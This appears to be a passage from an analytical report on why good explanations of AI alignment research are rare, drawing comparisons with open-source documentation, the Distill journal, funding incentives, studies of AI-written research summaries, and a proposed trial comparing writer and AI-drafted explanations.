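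These are rough figures. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. He counted 30 people at Google DeepMind, but a commenter thought its safety team had more than 40. Another commenter noticed that his estimates for past years kept rising whenever he revised them, and suggested that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100 percent, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese agreed that there was a pattern but thought changes in his method might explain it. His list also includes some organisations that work on computer security or forecasting, so not all of these people would want to read about alignment.

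The table applies the 100-hour example to McAleese's figures. The total for each specialty adds up the organisations he put in that category. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how agents reason and pursue goals.

| Readers | Number | Hours saved at 15 minutes each | Hours saved at 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
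| Agent foundations | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Interpretability | 122 | about 30 | 244 |
| All technical safety research | 604 | 151 | 1,208 |

By this estimate, spending 100 hours explaining an idea is worthwhile if most of the field needs to know it. It looks like a poor use of time for an idea in agent foundations, unless many people outside the specialty would read the explanation. McAleese put each organisation in a single category, so the totals for specialties are even rougher than the overall figure. They also leave out students and other machine-learning researchers, who may be a distillation's main readers.

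An explanation also helps people who would otherwise give up on a paper and never learn the idea, and counting only the time saved misses this benefit. But an expert's time may be worth more than a newcomer's. If one hour of the explainer's time is worth three of a reader's, the explanation that saves two hours needs 150 readers instead of 50 to justify the time spent writing it.

Because the audience is small, generosity is also less likely to motivate someone to write an explanation than it is in software. Suppose an explanation takes 100 hours to write, saves its author ten hours of answering questions, and saves 300 readers two hours each. The author would have to value a stranger's hour at 15 percent of their own to think it worth writing (90/600). For the software tutorial with 10,000 readers, the figure was 0.76 percent, so the researcher has to be about 20 times as generous as the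 programmer.

### A journal that tried to provide credit

To address the problem, Olah and Carter helped run *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that published explanations with interactive diagrams. Its editors believed researchers would write more explanations if they could publish them as proper papers and get the usual academic credit.

When the editors suspended the journal, Distill (2021) explained that they no longer believed this theory. They said that publishing in a journal hadn't made much difference to how institutions treated unusual work, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones didn't even when a journal published them. The editors now thought the main obstacle was the effort an article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required, rather than the lack of somewhere to publish.

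This statement deserves some weight because its authors were giving up a theory they had volunteered years of work to, and Olah was one of the four people who drafted it. But it isn't strong evidence that credit doesn't matter, because *Distill* tested one way of providing credit, and if many institutions ignored the journal, researchers who published there got little more credit than before. The editors' conclusion about effort may also apply less to ordinary written explanations, which don't need interactive diagrams.

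Like many open-source projects, the journal was short of reviewers' time. Its volunteer editors often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article, about as much work as writing a short one themselves. Some of this help would have earned them authorship, but an editor who was also an author couldn't decide impartially whether to publish. Several editors burned out. Distill (2018) attributed the journal's low output, 12 papers by then, partly to its small pool of potential authors and editors.

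### The call for distillers and the reply

In April 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a call on LessWrong for distillers, people who would specialise in finding the intuition and examples behind other researchers' mathematics, either independently or alongside a particular researcher. He argued that many technical alignment researchers explain their ideas poorly, and that those who explain them well publish later because explaining takes time. One of his own posts came out about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics, because it took so long to explain.

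The user riceissa replied the following month in *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022), which distinguished four strategies: encouraging people to explain, paying them, mentoring them, and studying explanation as a science. Calls and prizes make sense as the main strategy if enough people can already explain well, but riceissa thought almost nobody could do it reliably. Bright high-school students write terrible proofs and terrible explanations. They can learn to write good proofs from a course or a few textbooks, but there is no comparable course for explanations. Encouragement and money alone would therefore produce a lot of mediocre explanations.

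Wentworth endorsed this in a comment under riceissa's post, writing that his call had taken little effort to write but hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. He added that money could still help if funders could find the few people who explain well, which he expected to be unusually easy because anyone can read their work. The danger is that readers can think they understand something when they don't, so he suggested having them use what they have learned.

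Another commenter went further, saying that most distillations on the forum, including many of their own, had been useful as a learning exercise but "completely useless for most other people". The commenter gave no count to support this harsh judgement. If it is right, the writers got most of the benefit, which is the reverse of the free-rider problem.

Since then, people have tried to write more explanations. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a LessWrong page that collects posts on the subject, lists at least 15 posts from 2022 with some form of the word "distil" in their titles, and at least 11 from 2023. Some are explanations, and others are about a student contest, a training programme and two fellowships. The page lists very few from later years, which could mean that interest fell, that the term went out of fashion, or that people stopped adding posts to the page.

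The page also suggests that the shortage is uneven. It lists at least four introductions to infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to reason when none of your hypotheses describes the world exactly. In 2022 there was a paid job to help communicate it. Perhaps the earlier introductions didn't work for most readers, or perhaps the theory appealed to people who like explaining mathematics. In either case, the number of explanations is a poor measure of whether the field has the ones it needs.

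### What the testimony can show

More recent statements are scarce. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025), which covers research in general, reports that nothing has replaced *Distill*. Oderinwale attributes this mostly to incentives, since academics are too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, and measures of impact such as the h-index, which counts a researcher's well-cited publications, were designed for traditional papers. But Oderinwale also suggests that skill matters, because each *Distill* article took a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert. No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked alignment researchers whether they lack good explanations, or why they don't write them.

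The evidence therefore consists of testimony from people who care enough about explanation to write about it. They mostly agree that good distillations are rare but disagree about why. Their testimony can't show how many important ideas lack a good explanation, or how much time researchers lose as a result. It is also partly out of date. McAleese estimates that the number of technical researchers has doubled since 2022, so each good explanation now has more potential readers.

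Measuring the problem wouldn't be very difficult in such a small field. Researchers could ask a few hundred people which ideas they had tried and failed to understand in the past year. For each of the most common answers, they could give newcomers either the original paper or the best available explanation, then set them a problem that requires the idea. If the newcomers did equally badly with both, the field would need better explanations of those ideas. If the explanations worked but nobody had found them, it would need a better list of what already exists.

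### Comparing the two kinds of work

The table compares a beginner's tutorial for a popular open-source library with a distillation of an alignment paper.

| | Software tutorial | Alignment distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone, at no extra cost | Anyone, if the author posts it openly |
| Who needs it least | The maintainers | The researcher who had the idea |
| Credit | Usually less than for code | Usually less than for new results |
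| Pay | Often none | Often a salary or grant, but for other work |
| Readers | Thousands or millions | Probably hundreds or a few thousand |
| How to check it | Run the software | Ask an expert, or test a reader |
| Effect on the subject | May expose a bad design | May change the idea |
| What the author learns | Usually little | Often a lot |

The first three rows make the comparison tempting, and they hold up fairly well. The claim about credit is the least certain. Olah and Carter make it about research in general, as does Oderinwale, and most of the alignment researchers on McAleese's list work for companies, institutes or charities, where an h-index may matter less than in a university.

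### Who would pay for an explanation?

Unlike an open-source project that relies on volunteers, a research organisation can tell an employee to write an explanation. But it still has to decide whether the explanation is worth the employee's time, and most of the benefit would go to people who work elsewhere.

By McAleese's estimates, the largest employer of technical safety researchers is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50. If 100 hours of explaining saved each of them two hours, the institute would only just break even, and any other organisation on the list that did the same work would lose time. If everyone in the field read the explanation, it would save about 1,200 hours. So the free-rider problem remains, but between organisations instead of individuals. An employer would rather explain the idea to its own staff in an internal talk, which takes less time but doesn't help anyone outside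 the organisation.

Employers do have other reasons to publish explanations. A clear explanation may attract good applicants or persuade other researchers to build on the work. A foundation that funds many groups would also take more of the benefit into account than any single group does. These reasons are probably why organisations publish as much explanation as they do, but they favour work that makes the organisation look good over, say, a careful account of somebody else's theory.

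In a small field, it may also make sense to write less and talk more. Suppose a researcher can explain an idea in a one-hour call but would need 100 hours to write an equally good explanation. Writing it saves the researcher time only if more than 100 people would otherwise ask for a call. A researcher in a specialty of eight people may never get that many requests, whereas the author of a popular software library could get them in a month. But conversation works much less well for a student on another continent than for people who know the researcher or feel able to ask.

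### An explanation can't be tested like code

A reader of a software tutorial can run the code and see whether it works. An explanation of why an AI system might deceive its developers rarely comes with a similar test, so readers may find it clear and enjoyable and still misunderstand the argument.

A commenter on riceissa's post noted that a writer who misunderstands the subject can produce a misleading explanation that becomes very popular, while one who understands the subject but not beginners can produce an explanation that experts admire and beginners can't follow. Praise from either experts or beginners is therefore a weak check on an explanation's quality.

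The researcher who came up with an idea is often the best person to catch mistakes in an explanation of it, but that researcher has new results to pursue. Open-source projects have the same reviewing bottleneck, though it may be worse in alignment research, because a project can train more reviewers while a new theory may have only a handful of people who understand it. But a published paper doesn't change, so an explanation of it doesn't go out of date the way documentation does, although later research may show that the paper was wrong.

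Teachers get around the difficulty of checking by watching the student and correcting confusion as it arises. When someone under the same post suggested that exposition was just teaching, riceissa replied that a written explanation is harder because it has to work with nobody there to answer questions. Software tutorials have the same problem, but their readers at least find out that something has gone wrong when the code doesn't run.

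### When the explainer learns something

Most maintainers already understand the software they are documenting. Newcomers to alignment often write a distillation to understand the paper, so their incentives are different. Suppose a student who has studied a paper spends ten hours writing it up, and this saves them 15 hours of confusion later. The write-up is worth the student's time even if nobody reads it. An expert could write a much better explanation, but it might take 100 hours and save the expert only ten.

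We should therefore expect many distillations by beginners and few by experts, which is roughly what the commenter who found most distillations useless complained about. Free riding explains only why experts write so few. The beginners' distillations aren't better because their authors lack skill, since they are learning the subject and learning to write at the same time. Some of the people Arya and colleagues interviewed about their software tutorials also learned by explaining, but they weren't necessarily beginners, and their readers could run the code.

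Experts may gain more from explaining than the example suggests, because trying to explain an idea can show them where it is muddled. An alignment theorist whose concepts are still unsettled could learn more from writing an introduction than a NumPy maintainer could. This makes it slightly puzzling that experts write so few explanations. Perhaps researchers get most of this benefit from private notes and discussions with colleagues, and gain little more from publishing a polished version.

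Olah and Carter think that explaining an idea often changes it. When it does, explaining is also a kind of research. Other researchers may recognise better notation for a theory as a contribution, for example, so distillation needn't always earn little credit. But it needs someone who could have done other research instead, so the problem of opportunity cost remains. Olah and Carter conclude that a field can't leave distillation to non-experts, and that it can't rely on one person writing a textbook, because nobody has the energy to refine every idea from scratch.

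### The documentation of alignment tools

Alignment researchers also write software, so some explanatory work in alignment is software documentation. TransformerLens is an open-source Python library for studying the inner workings of language models. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can and will do. Both need the same kinds of documentation as NumPy, and readers can run the examples in it.

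The reasons for writing documentation probably differ between Inspect and TransformerLens. The institute pays staff to do evaluations, and it can compare its results with other organisations' more easily if they also use Inspect. It therefore has a reason to help newcomers, as a company does when it sells support for free software. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, and a library that begins as a researcher's own tool is closer to the usual open-source case. Researchers who build such tools want to do experiments, and writing documentation takes time away from that. But if they want others to build on their methods, they have a reason to make the tool easy to use. Nobody appears to have measured the quality of either project's documentation, so these are predictions.

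Some documentation for these tools is also distillation. The posts on *Distillation & Pedagogy* include an illustrated guide to induction heads, which are parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern it has already seen. A tutorial that has readers find an induction head with TransformerLens teaches both the library and the research. Oderinwale recommends notebooks for explaining research because they combine text, code and results in a document that readers can run and change. For example, readers can test the claim that removing an induction head makes the model worse at continuing repeated patterns by removing the head themselves.

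Comparing the work of interpretability researchers who write tutorials for a tool and also explain theories that have no code could help separate the possible causes of the shortage, because their employer, colleagues and writing ability are the same in both cases. If their tutorials helped newcomers much more than their other explanations, the likely reason would be that readers can test a tutorial for themselves. If both were equally rare and equally good, a lack of time or credit would be the better explanation.

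## Which documentation remedies could work for alignment research?

A remedy that helped software should help alignment research only if the conditions that made it work also hold there. The two most important are that somebody can check the explanation and that the author wants something a project, employer or funder can withhold. Employers can give alignment researchers time to check explanations, which volunteer maintainers often lack, but few people understand any particular theory well enough to check it. Researchers can also usually publish without anyone's approval.

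### A writer placed in a research group

Olah and Carter argue in *Research Debt* that a field can't hand distillation to less skilled non-experts. Season of Docs partly supports them. Catalyst's writer knew too little about energy to reorganise its documentation, while SymPy's writer, who had already contributed to the library's documentation, finished nine guides. But maintainers reviewed the pages in both projects, and nobody asked the SymPy writer to improve the mathematics.

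The claim is therefore probably right about only some research debt. A writer with a technical background can fix poor exposition if the researcher answers questions. They probably can't find the right notation for a muddled theory, but they can find out where it is muddled. One project in the last Season of Docs reported to Google that writing the documentation had exposed ambiguities in its interface, some of which it had to resolve before it could describe them. A writer who keeps asking what a theorist means by "goal" could expose ambiguities in the same way, though the theorist would still have to resolve them.

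The journal *Distill* came closest to trying this. Its editors were researchers with long experience writing explanations, and they worked with authors on diagrams and prose. In 2018, *Distill* estimated that this help took 20 to 80 hours per article. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), one author describes re-reading a textbook, watching lectures and deleting the whole draft a couple of times. The author found the process frustrating but thought it made people better researchers.

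By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers, which had more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations each. That citation average would have put it in the top 2 percent of journals, though the editors called the comparison unfair because a journal that publishes very little can be more selective. These figures also don't show how much the editors' help added, because nobody compared the articles with similar ones written without it.

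Distill's editors had three problems mentoring authors that a research group could avoid by having a writer on staff. The editors found that their advice often came too late, after an author had settled the article's foundations. They also had to accept or reject the people they were mentoring, which was hard on both sides, and they did all this on top of their jobs. A staff writer could start while the research was still going on, would have no power to reject it, and would be paid for the work.

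Some people have already done this job informally. *At what point can large language models start to do distillation*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Mark Xu, who worked with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano and wrote up some of their ideas. Xu apparently did this on the way to doing technical research himself. If other distillers do the same, groups could hire writers who understand the subject but would lose many of them just as they became good at the work.

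According to the same page, the hardest step will be finding a researcher or team to work with. The researchers' time need not be the obstacle. If a group publishes ten papers a year and explaining each one takes a researcher ten hours, the total is 100 hours, or about 5 percent of one person's working year. A volunteer maintainer with four spare hours a week would have to spend half of them on this work, but the leader of a research group can make it part of somebody's job.

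Training people to write distillations is a less developed remedy. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a six-week course planned for September 2022, in which groups of three or four would decide what makes a distillation helpful, write one and review how it went. One applicant thought the opening weeks were too theoretical and that people should write and get feedback from the start. The published outline doesn't have newcomers read the finished distillations and try to use them, so participants might have learned what their classmates admired rather than what helped readers.

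### An explanation required before release

NumPy's maintainers can require a reference page because they control what goes into the library, but nobody has that control over alignment research. An author who dislikes a journal's requirements can post the paper on arXiv or the Alignment Forum instead, and *Distill*'s own editors came to think that most authors would do better to publish their articles themselves.

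Employers and funders are in a stronger position. Google held back 60 percent of each Season of Docs grant until the project submitted a case study, and in 2021 and 2022 all but one project did. A foundation that held back even a tenth of an alignment grant would probably get an explanation from nearly every recipient. Many of these explanations would be perfunctory, though, just as NumPy contributors write what the rule demands and little more.

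The funder could test a reader so that poor writing is less likely to satisfy the rule. Someone from outside the project would read the explanation, then state its main claim, the evidence for it and a result that would count against it. The recipient would get the rest of the money once a reader got these right. The test would take a few hours per grant, but recipients might choose easy claims to explain.

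Such a rule could also delay results. In 2018 *Distill*'s editors worried that their high standards encouraged authors to hold back early findings. A delay would be harmful if, for example, an alignment team had found that a widely used safety method fails. The funder could let the team publish a rough account immediately and give it three months to explain the result properly.

The requirement should also be small. If a summary takes eight hours to write and saves each reader 15 minutes, it needs 32 readers to save as much time as it took. Most papers could plausibly find that many, but few would find the 400 needed to justify 100 hours of work. A funder with 40 grants could test the requirement by imposing it on 20 of them, chosen at random. After a year, the funder would compare how well outsiders understood each group's results and how long those results took to appear.

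### Repeated questions turned into pages

Theorists in small specialties may hear each question too rarely to save time by writing a public page that answers it. Someone who teaches an introductory alignment course is more likely to save time this way, since each new group of students is likely to get stuck in the same places.

Authors would do better to collect questions where people already ask them, such as in courses, reading groups and talks, than to rely on readers to send them. Oderinwale points out that most arXiv papers have no comments on alphaXiv, a site where people can comment on them, perhaps because researchers don't want to criticise their colleagues in public.

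People also ask AI assistants questions that a paper's author never sees, so many readers could get stuck on the same step without the author finding out. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested one way of using such questions. In the study, 50 people without medical training each read six summaries of medical research. Experts had written the first three. For the other three, the reader first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and an AI system then wrote a summary based on that conversation. Readers understood more with the AI summaries and rated them more highly.

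The comparison is biased toward the AI summaries, because readers spent extra time discussing the research before they read them. Everyone also read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped them understand the AI summaries. Only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage finished the study, and those who found it confusing may have been more likely to drop out. Chan and colleagues also found that tailoring summaries to readers could introduce false statements and reinforce readers' existing biases. The result is still a reason to find out what readers want to know before explaining something.

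Pages written this way could be short and reusable. Oderinwale suggests that authors share explanatory diagrams and other components that anyone can embed in a new paper, and cites nLab, a wiki for mathematics, physics and philosophy, as a model of continuous editing. One good page on induction heads could serve dozens of interpretability papers. Oderinwale acknowledges that writing the first set of explanations would take a lot of work. An alignment course could start by writing pages for a random half of the questions that one group of students asked most often, then counting how often the next group asked each question.

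### Requests to experts that promise credit

Chen and colleagues asked economists to comment on Wikipedia articles, and the economists wrote more when an article was close to their own research. In alignment, the closest possible match is asking researchers to check an explanation of their own paper. They need no preparation, and most people care whether others describe their work correctly.

Promising academic credit is a less convincing remedy. When *Distill* launched, Nielsen explained there that it had the standard registrations of a scholarly journal and that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, which would help authors get credit. The articles were cited, yet the journal still published few papers. If authors had mainly wanted citations, more of them should have written for it.

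A prize attracted more interest: *Distill* received 59 entries for its 2018 award, nearly five times the number of papers it had published. Several entries were lecture series lasting many hours, which the editors had no good way to judge, and by August they hadn't chosen a winner. People may have entered work they had already done, so the entries don't show that the prize prompted new explanations. But they suggest that more good explanation existed than the journal could publish, and that judging it was a bottleneck.

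Judging explanations is especially awkward in a small field, because the best judges are often the authors. Critics accused *Distill* of promoting its own editors, and the editors responded by leaving out some of their own articles that they thought would help readers. An alignment prize would face the same suspicion, but less if newcomers' performance on a problem decided the winner.

A distiller could test whether offering credit makes authors more likely to help by sending draft explanations of 60 papers to their authors and asking each for a half-hour check. In half of the emails, chosen at random, the distiller would also offer to name the author as a reviewer. With only 30 people in each group, the test could detect only a very large effect. It would mainly be useful for learning how many authors reply and how many mistakes they correct.

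### Payment by the people who benefit

Companies relied on the Linux man-pages, so they agreed to pay Alejandro Colomar after he stopped maintaining them. Nobody relies on an explanation that doesn't exist yet, so alignment distillers can't pressure readers into paying for it by stopping work.

Each reader lost only a little when *Distill* stopped in 2021, and the old articles remained free. The editors considered handing the journal to others but decided against it, partly to preserve its character. They also feared that a half-hearted *Distill* would discourage people from starting something better. According to Oderinwale, nothing had replaced it by April 2025, so the journal's existence probably wasn't what had held others back.

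Season of Docs ended for different reasons than *Distill*, as far as anyone outside Google can tell. *Distill* had committed experts but no money to pay for their time, and the work exhausted them. Season of Docs had money, but all of it came from Google, which ended the programme without saying why. Both left tools that anyone can still use, a template for interactive articles from *Distill* and a tool for auditing documentation from Google. To avoid both weaknesses, a fund for alignment explanations would need to pay experts for their time and have several donors.

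Organisations that employ alignment researchers could jointly fund explanations of research. Suppose ten of them, each with 30 researchers, split the funding for 40 explanations that take 100 hours each. Each organisation funds 400 hours. If each of its researchers reads ten of the explanations and saves two hours on each, the organisation saves 600 hours. An organisation that funded those ten explanations by itself would need 1,000 hours of work to save the same 600.

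Each organisation would do better still if the other nine paid without it. One way around this is a conditional pledge, in which each organisation promises to pay only if at least eight others sign. This would cost very little to try, because nobody pays unless enough sign. If too few signed, it would suggest that employers don't expect to gain much from explanations, or that they expect foundations to pay for them.

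### AI drafts that authors check

Researchers put off explaining their work because it takes time away from new results. If an AI system writes the draft, the researcher only has to correct it. The time saved depends on the kinds of mistakes in the draft, and the most common kind in research summaries is hard to notice.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the limits on who or what it applied to, turned a past-tense finding into a present-tense fact, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For instance, if an alignment paper reported that a training method reduced deception in two small models, a summary might state that the method reduces deception. The paper's author might not notice the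 change, because the words are familiar and the author knows what they are supposed to mean.

In a comparison using 100 medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for expert ones. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The measure is strict because it counts present-tense conclusions, which can be justified, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

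Newer systems still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures how far the main conclusions of research reports written by seven systems go beyond the documents they cite. On one set of questions, an AI judge found materially overstated conclusions in 27 percent of cases for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about half for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

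Part of the reason is that the systems rarely open the sources they cite. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full texts, instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

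| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full texts | 23% | 51% |
| Full texts and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The judge's scores are imperfect, since a person who scored some of the same claims agreed with 62 percent of its verdicts that a claim was materially overstated. The improvement is probably real even if the exact percentages are wrong, because the same judge scored every version. Someone drafting an explanation of a single paper can easily supply the full text, so the bottom row is the most relevant.

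Software could also help with the checking. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six AI systems whether anyone had already studied particular research questions, including 40 from newly accepted papers. The systems claimed 43 times that an earlier paper had nearly answered one of these 40 questions, and 34 of those claims were wrong. But when Zyskind asked them to check each of those earlier papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger test on questions built from published papers, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

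Suppose a draft makes 20 claims about earlier work and five are wrong. At those rates, a separate check would flag about four of the wrong claims and one correct one. The researcher could start with the five flagged claims, but about half the time the check would miss at least one mistake. Zyskind's tests were about whether research was new, so the rates may differ for ordinary explanations.

Some evidence is more favourable to AI. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists in machine learning and language processing checked AI-written statements of what 50 papers had contributed. They judged 91.7 percent fully supported and none unsupported. There were four or five statements per paper, so if the problems are spread at random, roughly a third of the papers have at least one statement that is only partly supported. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature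 Summarization* (2026), summaries by specialists only narrowly beat those by AI, and the specialists ranked the human summary first 52 percent of the time. The comparison used older AI models, such as GPT-4o.

Authors are the best people to catch technical mistakes in a draft summary of their paper, but they may not object if it makes the paper sound more important. Peters and Chin-Yee found generalised conclusions in 54 percent of the 200 original abstracts, so even a faithful summary would often repeat an overstatement. Authors should therefore check the technical content, and somebody else should check whether the conclusions are overstated.

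Readers can already ask an AI assistant to explain a paper, but the author can't correct those private summaries. The main reason to publish an AI-drafted explanation is that the author can correct it once for everyone. For a paper that only five people will read, private summaries are probably good enough. Nobody appears to have published a test of author-checked AI drafts in alignment.

### Does research by AI need more explanation?

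AI systems now do some alignment research themselves, which makes it harder for people to keep up. Suppose a researcher has 180 hours a year for reading, and each paper takes five hours to understand. They can read 36 papers, or 6 percent of the output of a field that produces 600 a year. If AI raises the output to 3,000, the share falls to about 1 percent, and explanations that halved the reading time would raise it only to about 2 percent. The field would then benefit more from people or tools that pick out the results worth reading, which would address the kind of research debt that Olah and Carter call noise.

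Explanations also become harder to check. If an AI agent finds a training method by trying hundreds of variations, the person supervising it may know that the method works but not why. There is no author who can correct the explanation, and working out why the method succeeds requires new research.

In other ways, an agent's work should be easier to explain. An agent can write an explanation without giving up a career opportunity, and its developers can keep a record of everything it tried. They can also refuse to accept its results until it has explained them, a rule that a journal can't impose on people. That rule could therefore work well for agents, provided that someone outside the project tests whether the explanations are good. The resources needed for testing would then limit how many of the results people could rely on.

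### A trial that one funder could afford

The most useful trial would compare a writer's explanation with an AI draft, and both with what readers already have, which is the paper and an AI assistant. It could take six months:

1. The organisers choose 12 recent alignment papers whose authors agree to take part, and which people outside the authors' own groups say they want to understand.
2. Before anyone writes an explanation, a researcher who won't be writing any sets two problems for each paper that need its main idea. The researcher also writes ten statements about what the paper showed, five of which go beyond its evidence.
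3. Each paper gets two explanations. A writer spends 40 hours on one, with five hours of the author's time. An AI system drafts the other from the full text, a separate AI check flags doubtful claims, and the author spends three hours on corrections. Four writers take three papers each, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's talent.
4. The organisers recruit 120 people who have finished an introductory alignment course. Each studies three papers for up to 90 minutes apiece. They get the writer's explanation for one, the AI draft for another and only the original for the third, in an order chosen at random. They may use an AI assistant throughout.
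5. The organisers then take away the texts and the assistant. Readers have half an hour to solve the first problem and decide which statements the paper supports.
6. Two weeks later, readers try the second problem for each paper, again without help.

Readers should be tested without an AI assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 201 people worked through reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with an AI assistant, and then all did three more without it. The paper concluded that the help left people worse at working alone. Even if alignment researchers will always have an assistant, the test should not allow one, because readers who can't solve the problem by themselves will find it hard to notice when the assistant overstates a result.

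The table gives a rough budget.

| Cost | Hours | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 480 | $50 | $24,000 |
| Authors of the papers | 96 | $100 | $9,600 |
| Readers | 840 | $25 | $21,000 |
| Setting the problems | 120 | $50 | $6,000 |
| Marking | 120 | $50 | $6,000 |
| Organising | 300 | $50 | $15,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$81,600** |

This is about half the maximum Google could have spent on grants in the last Season of Docs. The writers' rate is what SymPy paid, but someone who knows alignment might charge twice as much, which would bring the total to about $106,000.

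With 120 attempts per version, the trial would usually detect a difference of about 18 percentage points in the share of readers who solve the problem, but it could easily miss a five-point difference. Twelve papers are also too few to show which specialties benefit most, and authors who volunteer may explain their work unusually well.

The organisers should record how long readers study, because the AI draft might be the better choice even if it is slightly worse. The writer's version takes 42 more hours of people's time per paper. If it saves each reader two hours more than the AI draft does, it needs 21 readers to make up for that time. If it saves only 15 minutes more, it needs 168, which is more than McAleese's estimate of the number of people working on interpretability. In that case, a funder should pay authors to check AI drafts and keep the writers for the few ideas that the whole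 field needs.
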